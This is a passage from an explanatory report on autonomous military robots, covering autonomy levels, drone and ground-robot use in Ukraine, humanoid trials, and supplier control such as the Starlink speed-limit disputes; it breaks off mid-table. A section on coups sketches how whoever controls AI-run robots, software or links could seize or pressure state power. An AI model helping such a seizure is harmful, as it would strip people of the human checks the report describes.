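# Autonomous military robots and the concentration of power in the hands of technology leaders

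## What are autonomous military robots, and why does it matter who controls them?

A military robot is a machine with no one aboard that an armed force uses to scout, carry loads, clear mines or attack. The term covers flying drones, uncrewed boats, uncrewed ground vehicles (land robots on wheels, tracks or legs) and humanoids, which have legs, arms and hands so they can use spaces and tools made for people. Armed forces already used such machines in the Second World War, when Germany steered small tracked demolition charges by cable and the Soviet Union drove tanks by radio. Most of today's military robots still need a person's control, but software does a growing share of the steering, the searching and in some cases the attacking. This affects power as well as safety, because a force that needs fewer soldiers depends on fewer people to go along with its orders.

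A weapon's function, not its shape, determines whether it is autonomous, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Autonomy also doesn't require modern AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers it arguably an autonomous weapon.

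### Levels of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary for autonomous weapons comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how advanced the machine is.

The directive defines a remotely operated platform as one that a person elsewhere actively controls. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, rank and track possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can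 monitor and stop, because they can still attack without further input. The directive does not cover mines or unarmed robots, so it would not apply to a humanoid that only carried ammunition boxes.

The 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the current version, from 2023, uses "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, which keeps the meaning the same. The 2023 wording may not last, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

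Other writers describe a human as being in, on or out of the decision "loop". "In the loop" roughly matches semi-autonomous, "on the loop" matches operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" means that no one supervises the attack.

Under the Pentagon's directive, the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive doesn't make clear whether the operator has still selected the targets. This matters because semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior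 review that the Pentagon requires for many autonomous ones.

Rules can also limit a weapon's autonomy where its engineering does not. Anduril, a US arms company, makes the Altius drones, which according to Just Security can recognise and track targets and coordinate their movements as a swarm. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. If only procedure and software limit a weapon's autonomy, whoever can change them can increase that autonomy without building a new machine.

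No treaty defines autonomous weapons. States have debated a definition for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Disputes over single verbs have delayed them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a dispute in 2025 over whether to add "identify" to a draft about weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Adding it narrows the definition, because software that chooses among objects a person has already identified would fit the shorter wording but not the longer one. By December 2025 the draft from the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included "identify, select, and engage", though nothing in it was final until everything was. The experts kept those three functions in the report they agreed on in September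 2026, so states now share a working description of an autonomous weapon, but not a binding one. Two months later a review conference gave the experts two more years to write an instrument. It left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### One strike at four levels of autonomy

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then selected what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to recognise targets visually.

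The same flight could have gone ahead at any level of autonomy. The table shows who would perform each step.

| Level | Launch | Navigation | Target selection | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Person | Person steers over a video link | Person picks the tanks on a screen | Person |
| Semi-autonomous | Person | Person or software | Person marks the tanks | Person, by marking them; software may time the hit |
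| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Person | Software | Software picks the tanks | Software, unless a person watching stops it |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Person | Software | Software picks the tanks | Software |

A drone that can fly itself is only semi-autonomous if a person chooses its target. Many drones in the war in Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 were semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, operators picked the final targets on their screens, while each drone could hold its course after it lost the radio signal.

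In the two autonomous rows, people still make decisions, but earlier. Someone sets the area and writes the target profile, which describes targets by heat, shape, movement or speed. The weapon compares this profile with what its sensors detect. The person who launches the weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

The real strike is harder to assign to a row. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone had cameras but apparently no antenna, which led Ukrainian air defence commanders to conclude that it flew fully autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with an account in which operators directed it to the petrol station, unless they set the destination before launch. The classification also depends on what counts as the target. The drone was arguably semi-autonomous if the operators chose the station and the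 software chose only the point of impact, but autonomous if they sent it to a district and the software selected a target there. The evidence is a reconstruction from wreckage, much of it by officers and experts on one side of the war, and does not settle the question.

### Four kinds of control

The levels of autonomy describe how much a person does during an attack, but not who that person is. Several people can have some control over the same robot.

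Legal command is the right to give orders that the law recognises. The White House memorandum describes a chain of command as a properly designated succession of people who exercise authority for a lawful objective. In the United States, that chain runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the officers in the field, and Congress can check parts of it. A current example is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported it as a new command under a four-star officer. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command remains a concept, and that Hegseth has directed the department to find a path to it by October 2027. The president may set it up under existing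 law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

Day to day, human operators launch the robots, steer or watch them, and switch them off. Each remotely operated drone may need its own pilot. Anduril, as quoted by Just Security, instead advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". This is a sales claim, and it still includes a human operator, but as each operator controls more robots, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.

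The supplier's control comes from software. A modern robot needs updates, repairs and often a licence, and the company that wrote its software may be able to withhold these or change how the robot behaves. The US government takes this possibility seriously. In its memorandum, the White House tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is not evidence that a company has ever switched off an army's weapons.

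A supplier can also exert control through the terms of sale. In early 2026 Anthropic, a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general models of the time), rejected contract changes that the Pentagon wanted. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the changes would have removed safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", responded with coercive measures against the company.

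Communication links are the fourth point of control. Orders and video travel by radio, cable or satellite. Whoever runs the link can cut it, and an enemy can jam it or send false signals. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. A drone without an antenna avoids jamming, but its own side cannot call it back after launch.

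Control of military robots can be split among several parties. Suppose an army owns a thousand drones outright. A general commands them, a sergeant at a screen operates them, one company maintains the flight software and another runs the satellites. Owning the drones does not stop the software company from refusing an update or the satellite company from closing the link, and it does not guarantee that the sergeant will obey the general.

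These forms of control also differ in what they allow. Someone who cuts a drone's communications link can ground it or leave it following its last instructions, but can't redirect it. Someone who can secretly install new software might be able to both disable and redirect it. The difference matters greatly for a seizure of power, because being able to disable an army's robots gives someone a way to pressure a government, while being able to direct them comes closer to having an army.

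### Coups and the concentration of power

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group. The group may come from outside the government, as when military officers depose a president, or it may include the person already in office. A fairly elected president who uses troops to close the legislature, or to stay in power after losing the next election, has also carried out a coup.

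Concentration of power is a broader term than "coup". It means that the ability to make decisions or coerce others shifts to fewer people, with fewer checks on them. A coup does this suddenly and illegally, but it can also happen slowly and legally. For example, an army might sign successive contracts with the same company until it can't operate without that company's consent, or a legislature might give the executive new powers over the armed forces without keeping any way to inspect how they are used.

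People who wanted to rule by force have needed many others to carry the weapons, and those others could refuse, desert or change sides. The worry is that if military robots took over enough of this work, a small group that controlled them could attempt an AI-enabled coup, one that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. The head of a company that supplies the robots, their AI or their communications might use that position to direct them, or to make a government depend on the company's goodwill. A president, prime minister or general who already has legal command might order machines that do not disobey to act against a parliament, a court or a crowd, where human troops could have held back. Both scenarios are forecasts. Neither the strike on Zaporizhzhia, an act of war between states, nor the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the terms of a contract is an example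 of them.

A measure that addresses one version of the problem may not help with the other, or may make it worse. The June 2026 memorandum has a rule on disabling and altering AI systems, and it also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In its introduction to an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations interprets this requirement as aimed at companies that limit the government's use of their technology. It adds that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Such provisions weaken a supplier's control over the robots, but they also leave fewer people outside the chain of command who could refuse an unlawful order from the top.

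## What can military robots do today without people?

As of late 2026, flying drones carry out most strikes in Ukraine, usually against targets that a person has picked. Ground robots make tens of thousands of trips a month there, mostly to deliver supplies, with an operator steering remotely. Humanoid robots are still in trials. All of these machines need more people than the word "uncrewed" suggests, and the number they need determines how much a leader would still depend on soldiers' cooperation today.

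### Flying drones

Ukraine's aerial drones flew more than 304,000 sorties in November 2025 and attacked or destroyed about 81,500 targets, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief of the armed forces, quoted in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság (*Új fegyver születik*, 2025). He credited drones with about 60% of strikes on enemy targets. In June 2026 the Ukrainian Defence Ministry gave a share of more than 90%, according to 24ur.com's *Fedorov* (2026), but it counted confirmed strikes in which drones played a part. In some of those strikes a drone may only have spotted the target for a gun crew, and a drone's camera also makes a hit easier to confirm, so part of the rise from 60% to 90% probably comes from the way of counting.

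Even on the lower figure, drones do much of the attacking. However, Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (2026) describes the drones that have changed reconnaissance and attack in this war as semi-autonomous, with AI that helps them navigate and aim, which implies that a person still picks the target. The strike on Zaporizhzhia suggests that some drones choose their own targets, but it is hard to tell from wreckage how many do.

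The November total comes to about 10,000 flights a day. Most flights still need a pilot, so an air campaign on this scale requires many people, although they sit some distance from the fighting.

### Ground robots

Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 11,028 in April, 19,935 in July and 31,398 in October, according to 24tv.ua's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026). The monthly figures for January through October add up to about 171,000. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that the number of units using the robots has grown from 117 to 230 in six months.

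Ukrainian units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The mission total therefore omits failed trips, and units have a reason to log every successful one. Official figures also disagree. Syrskyi reported 2,000 ground missions for November 2025, whereas the Delta figure in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) is more than 2,900. Better logging could explain some of the growth but hardly all of it, since the ministry had ordered almost twice as many robots by August as in the whole of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

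Most ground robot missions are supply runs. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot flies by video, have made a wide strip along the front too dangerous for trucks. A robot is lower and harder to spot, and nobody dies if it is hit. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of Ukraine's most experienced users of ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that robots handle 70% of that brigade's frontline logistics. Units also use robots to scout, launch drones, and lay and clear mines. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes an evacuation in which a medical battalion sent a robot into Russian-held territory for a wounded soldier, and it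 brought him back under repeated drone strikes.

The combat missions are few, but they matter most to the question of power because they come closest to replacing armed people. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told CNN that his machines took a Russian position in the summer of 2025 without a shot being fired. Two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones while the pilot sat miles away. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) calls his claim that this was the first such assault hard to corroborate. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced another capture without infantry in April 2026, which News Anyway describes as the first on record. National Guard troops reportedly cleared a fortified position near Kupiansk in the same way in May. An assault near Lyman in the autumn used 28 ground robots, according to 24tv.ua.

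Taking a position is easier for robots than holding it. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* notes that people still have to occupy the ground after even the most publicised robot assaults. The best counterexample is a single robot with a machine gun that, according to the Ukrainian army, held a position for 45 days in late 2025. But Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that it underwent maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times. The account of this episode again relies mainly on Zinkevych.

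Many robots do not last long. Near Kupiansk, they now survive three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, a commander in the Khartiia corps said in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). He blamed FPV drones and mines. His figure probably describes one of the worst sectors, because it cannot hold for the whole front. At four missions per robot, October's missions would have used up about 7,800 robots, but the ministry ordered an average of fewer than 3,000 a month up to August.

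Russian losses are even harder to establish. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that Ukraine claims more than 4,000 hits for that year, yet its General Staff's tally for the entire war since 2022 was 3,213 on 23 November. The two counts may define a hit differently, and both come from Ukraine. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. If so, an army that gives a job to robots still needs people in reserve who can do it.

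Little of a ground robot's work is automatic. Ihor Shmyryov heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. He told UNITED24 Media, in *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone*, that the operator controls the robot remotely, monitors it and makes the key decisions during the mission. He also said that autonomy was developing quickly. There are already exceptions, such as an AI-assisted gun robot that a sea drone put ashore, according to Bidochko.

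### Humanoids

In February 2026 the American start-up Foundation Future Industries sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots to Ukraine. They delivered and collected cargo in dangerous areas, with support from the US government and in cooperation with Ukrainian officials. Most public information about the trial comes from the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, as reported by CNBC. He said the trial showed that the robots were useful for logistics.

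A trial of two Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots in Ukraine showed several limitations. Kravchenko's *CNBC*, a Ukrainian summary of a report on the trial, lists a carrying capacity of about 20 kilograms, too little protection against water and too short a running time. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* concludes from the same report that the robots are not ready for real deployment. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) adds that a humanoid in the field needs stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. Two robots are too few to establish a failure rate, and the trial covered only logistics and reconnaissance, not combat.

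The US Army's xTechHumanoid competition examined a wider range of technology. Kent reports in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, an Army text, that 103 teams submitted papers and that nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their work at a Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026. Of the five winners, only IHMC Robotics, a research institute in Florida, built a complete humanoid. Two others make power systems, another makes fingertip sensors that detect force and slip, and the last writes software that turns a commander's intent into separate actions for a robot. The winners give a fair picture of the field, in which many of the parts a robot soldier would need are still separate research projects.

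Alex, a complete humanoid robot, has some ballistic protection and combines AI with human control. Its developer says it runs for just over two hours on a battery and carries a little more than 15 kilograms (24tv.ua, *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*). *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October that the Army's requirements exceeded the current state of the art. Alex also collapsed, and people took it away on a gurney.

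China made about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, by one bank's estimate. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents, official publications and company documents on the military use of humanoids, and reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had deployed an armed one with an operational unit. The PLA could have done so secretly, but the documents suggest that its work is at an early stage. In May 2025 it invited bids for a single humanoid. In June 2026 it set aside roughly $300,000 for a system that would gather training data for humanoids from cameras, radar and recorded movements, and label it. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled the 2025 orders.

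The plans go much further than the purchases. In August 2025, researchers at a PLA university modelled an assault in which six robots, a mix of humanoids, robot dogs and vehicles, help troops clear a building room by room, using equipment that might exist in five to ten years. The state-owned arms maker Norinco says its Fuxi humanoid can already stand guard, patrol and scout. Norinco also offers a system that lets a person operate the robot remotely, which avoids having the humanoid make all its own decisions, the problem many roboticists consider the hardest.

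Makers and promoters expect faster progress than the tests support. Foundation said in July 2026 that humanoids might become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). The company says that a successor, the Phantom MK2, can carry 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust. It plans to start producing the robot in early 2027, but InternetUA reports that it fell behind on wages in October. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy dismissed as defence minister in July, announced a goal in September of having a humanoid kill an enemy soldier within six months. The accompanying video was AI-generated. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters that humanoids are not yet practical battlefield systems but could well be in five to ten years.

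### What holds the machines back

Power is the most obvious limit on humanoid robots, which use energy just to stand and keep their balance, while a tracked vehicle can stop and wait. The battery of Alex, a humanoid, lasts just over two hours. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian Termit, a tracked supply robot, spent 88.5 hours on the move over 18 sorties in a month, or almost five hours per sortie.

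OBOZ.UA's *Ограниченно пригодны* (2026) reports that the Phantom MK-1 has about 20 motors, all of which must work for the robot to function properly. Suppose each motor has a 99% chance of lasting through a task and failures are independent. The chance that all 20 last is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one task in five would end with at least one failed motor. The 99% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why a robot that performs well in a short demonstration may fail often in daily use. Mud, cold and shellfire would make each motor more likely to fail.

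A robot that depends on an operator also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or imitate. Ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, according to Kirichenko, but they are not immune. A robot could steer itself instead, but it would have to interpret its surroundings, which is difficult. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) compares the task with that of a self-driving car. Driving is hard to automate even with traffic laws and road markings, which a battlefield lacks. Making sense of a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on board makes the robot more expensive and complex, while putting it elsewhere means the robot needs a radio link again.

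Robots have more difficulty judging people than terrain. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognise surrender, which can depend on context and intent. When the two Russians surrendered in 2025, a person watching through the cameras could tell what they meant. A robot guarding a street or a parliament would have to judge the intent of every passer-by.

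Wheeled and tracked robots also cost less than humanoids. A Phantom costs about $150,000, while the supply robots of the 3rd Assault Brigade had a base price of around $22,000, according to Kyiv Post. The Modern War Institute reports that one brigade's robots can carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms). Wheeled or tracked robots can carry about ten times a Phantom's load at about a seventh of the price. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) adds that they are simpler and have a lower profile, which may help them survive.

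Humanoids have an advantage where the surroundings suit the human body. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that these places include buildings, tunnels and ship interiors, but that other robots are cheaper and easier to deploy for simple scouting or supply. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, argues in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that military vehicles, tools and weapons are built for people, so a humanoid could drive a Humvee or fire a machine gun without any redesign. He also says hands will have to be one of the field's biggest hardware innovations.

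### How many people does a robot need?

A military robot needs an operator, a mechanic and someone to load its cargo, but the usual comparisons leave these people out and count only the soldiers it replaces. In a typical example, UNITED24 Media says one robot can move 500 kilograms of supplies, which can otherwise take up to ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each. A robot may also replace the medic and two stretcher-bearers who might be needed to evacuate a wounded soldier.

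By a rough estimate, steering the Termit for the month took a little more than half of one operator's 160 working hours, assuming the same person drove it for all 88.5 hours it was moving. If it carried 200 kilograms on each of its 18 sorties, it delivered 3.6 tonnes. Soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each would have needed 72 to 90 trips to move the same load.

The same method works for a brigade. The Lowy Institute reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, and equates this with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. A soldier can make more than one trip a month, so the 10,000 is a number of loads. Robots carrying 200 kilograms at a time would need 1,000 trips. At the Termit's pace, those trips would take about 56 robots and 4,900 hours of steering, or the full-time work of about 31 operators. Kyiv Post reports that the brigade's unit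 has several dozen robots, which suggests that this estimate is roughly right.

The 31 operators are a minimum, because robots create other work:

- Mechanics repair the robots, and other soldiers load and charge them. The armed robot that held its position for 45 days needed attention every second day.
- When a robot gets stuck in mud or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to recover it, as Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes in a mechanised brigade near Kupiansk.
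- Someone has to maintain the radio or satellite link, and the software in which units record their missions.
- Operators need training, which can take a few months. The Strategist, an Australian defence journal, calls this a bottleneck, because not every brigade can spare soldiers from the front for so long.

Suppose each operator needs two other people for this work. The brigade's supply robots would then need about 90 people. Carrying the same 200 tonnes on foot, with each soldier making one trip a night, would take about 150 soldiers at 45 kilograms a load, or about 330 at 20 kilograms. On these assumptions, robots cut the workforce by between a third and three-quarters. They reduce the danger by much more, because few of the 90 ever enter the zone that enemy drones patrol, while all the carriers would have to cross it every night and many would not survive the month. Bidochko similarly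 concludes in War on the Rocks, though without these calculations, that the robot fleet still needs people, but fewer of them in the zone where the enemy can kill them.

Ukrainian officers and officials often give a figure of about 30% for what robots can save, but some mean casualties and others mean the number of infantry needed. A General Staff model from 2024 estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units could manage with up to 30% fewer frontline infantry. Zinkevych told CNN that his goal for 2026 was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots. All three figures are estimates or aims.

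The table sets out which jobs automation is reducing.

| Job | Who does it in late 2026 | Is automation reducing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies and wounded soldiers | Robots for a large share in some brigades, soldiers elsewhere | Yes, more than any other job |
| Steering | Usually one operator per machine | Partly in the air, where software can fly the final approach; less on the ground |
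| Choosing targets | A person in most cases | In some aerial drones |
| Holding ground | Infantry, with a few armed robots | Barely |
| Loading, charging and repair | Soldiers and mechanics | Not yet |
| Recovering stuck robots | Soldiers, sometimes on foot | Not yet |

Better software could reduce the number of people needed to steer robots, even without new hardware. A company commander with the call sign Grek told News Anyway that robots already let fewer soldiers coordinate systems than before, though he gave no numbers. If one operator could supervise five supply robots, the brigade in the example would need about six operators instead of 31. It would still need infantry and people to load, repair and recover the robots.

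Most of those remaining jobs need hands, so humanoids matter more to this count than their poor results in the field suggest. Fedorov wants them to load machine guns, change batteries and install sensors. LeBlanc says interest in his company's robots has so far been greatest for aircraft maintenance, and he imagines two humanoids traveling with a large drone and servicing it wherever it lands. Machines that could reload and repair other machines would replace most of the people still in the table. But in the Ukrainian trial, the two humanoids mainly carried light loads. For now, anyone who wanted to use a brigade's robots against the wishes of its soldiers would have to find dozens of trained people willing to run them, and infantry to hold whatever the robots took.

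## How much control do technology leaders hold over military robots, and do they seek more?

A company that runs an army's communications can stop the army's robots without the cooperation of the people who operate or maintain them. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has been in that position in Ukraine since 2022, and its conduct there is the best evidence of what a supplier can do. In all the known episodes, a company cut, limited or refused a service, and no company head directed a state's armed robots. It is harder to establish whether technology leaders want more control, because the evidence is mostly statements by them and their rivals.

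### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's civilian internet service, which connects a terminal the size of a pizza box to thousands of satellites. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, some from SpaceX and some from donors such as Poland, the United States and Germany. Soldiers use them to talk to each other, and also mount them on drones so that operators can steer the drones far beyond the range of an ordinary radio.

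In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order who spoke to Reuters for an investigation (*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, Daily Asian Age, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine still retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson later.

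SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company "would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or what prompted the order. Its three sources believed that Musk feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, and a former White House staffer said that some senior US officials had the same fear.

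A better-known story about Crimea is weaker evidence. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk claimed that he had switched off Starlink coverage there to stop an attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that coverage had never been on and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. According to UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026), Musk added in November 2026 that sanctions against Russia had kept the service off and that activating it would have required State Department permission. If so, the US government shared responsibility for the refusal.

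SpaceX has also restricted particular uses of Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for attacks and had taken steps to prevent it. In early 2026, at Kyiv's request, SpaceX imposed speed limits and accepted only terminals on an approved list, to stop Russian forces from flying drones with smuggled terminals.

### The Starshield dispute of 2026

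The most serious dispute began on 14 October 2026 and concerned Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. Terminals on Ukrainian drones stopped working above about 160 kilometres per hour, as The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported. Nobody had warned the Ukrainian military, and units cancelled missions. The limit affected air defence as well as attack, because interceptor drones must fly fast to catch some Russian drones.

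The timing made Kyiv suspicious because Zelenskyy had said the day before that the Trump administration was threatening to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine halted its strikes on Russian oil refineries. Over the following days, the people who could have ordered the restriction gave conflicting accounts. The table draws on Censor.NET's chronology in *Musk explained Starlink restrictions* and on a letter from Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026).

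| Date in October 2026 | Speaker | Account of who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, set any limits on Starshield |
| 16 | President Donald Trump | Washington had no part in it |
| By 20 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon gave no such order; SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service |
| 21 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Decisions about Starlink access rested with SpaceX |
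| 24 | Musk | SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use civilian Starlink for offensive strikes |

Unnamed sources also disagreed about who ordered the restrictions. Engadget's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of being 'untruthful' about Starshield disruptions* reports that Reuters' sources traced the order to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's said Musk had given it himself. People familiar with the matter also attributed the restrictions to Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. In a third account, reported in Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction* (2026), Musk proposed the limit to Trump, who was pressing Kyiv to stop the refinery strikes.

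According to Infostart's *Elon Musk* (2026), SpaceX told US lawmakers that it had not changed how Starshield worked. The company said it had limited Starlink because Ukraine was using it for offensive air operations, and had later restored the service to fit its understanding of US policy. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy, replied that using Starlink for strikes deep inside Russia was physically impossible because the service does not work there and its existing speed limits would have prevented such use. Infostart adds that Ukraine could use the civilian service against Russian positions at the front and in occupied territory, so Musk's complaint may be partly right.

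The technical evidence tends to support Ukraine's version but doesn't settle the matter. Ordinary Starlink already had a speed limit of 160 kilometres per hour or less. A new limit at that speed should therefore have affected only drones using the military service, which allowed higher speeds, unless some drones were bypassing the civilian limit, as Musk claims.

Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, explained in a letter to Musk that Starshield and Starlink are hard to separate because Starshield, which the US government buys for Ukraine under a contract, runs over the commercial Starlink satellites. A government can therefore own the right to a service while the company operates the equipment. Himes argued that this arrangement did not entitle SpaceX to change the service on its own. It is still unknown whether SpaceX did so, and the senators asked for the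 contract terms on speed limits, suspension and modification.

Starlink was back to full speed by 24 October, after senators from both parties threatened to block the president's nominees and Trump reportedly telephoned Musk. Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, reported stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour, according to Yeni Şafak's *Musk defends Starlink curbs, says offensive drone use never permitted*. Political pressure worked, but it took about ten days, and Shaheen and Coons count nearly 4,000 Russian aerial attacks in that time. Many would have succeeded anyway, and the senators' letter doesn't estimate how many a faster connection would have stopped.

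On 12 November Zelenskyy reported new speed limits along the whole front. SpaceX replied, "This is false. There has been no change." Six days later Musk told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that Ukraine wanted to use a civilian system for attacks. "But do not ask me as a private individual to make kill decisions," he said. The principle is reasonable but hard to apply once an army depends on the service, because limiting the service can also lead to deaths.

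In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a group of House members from Silicon Valley wrote that either a private contractor had made a life-and-death decision on its own, or the president had restricted an ally's military communications. In the first case, the head of a company would have exercised power over another country's robots. In the second, the president would have used a company to exercise that power, without issuing a public order that Congress could examine. The conflicting denials made it hard to hold anyone responsible in either case.

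### How much armed forces depend on a few firms

The US armed forces increasingly rely on a small group of technology companies, including SpaceX, Anduril and Palantir. Anduril makes the Altius drones, and Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan operations. xAI, which developed the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The values below are totals or ceilings. A ceiling is the most a customer may spend, not what it has promised to pay.

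| Supplier | Work for the US government | Value | What the customer could lose if the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
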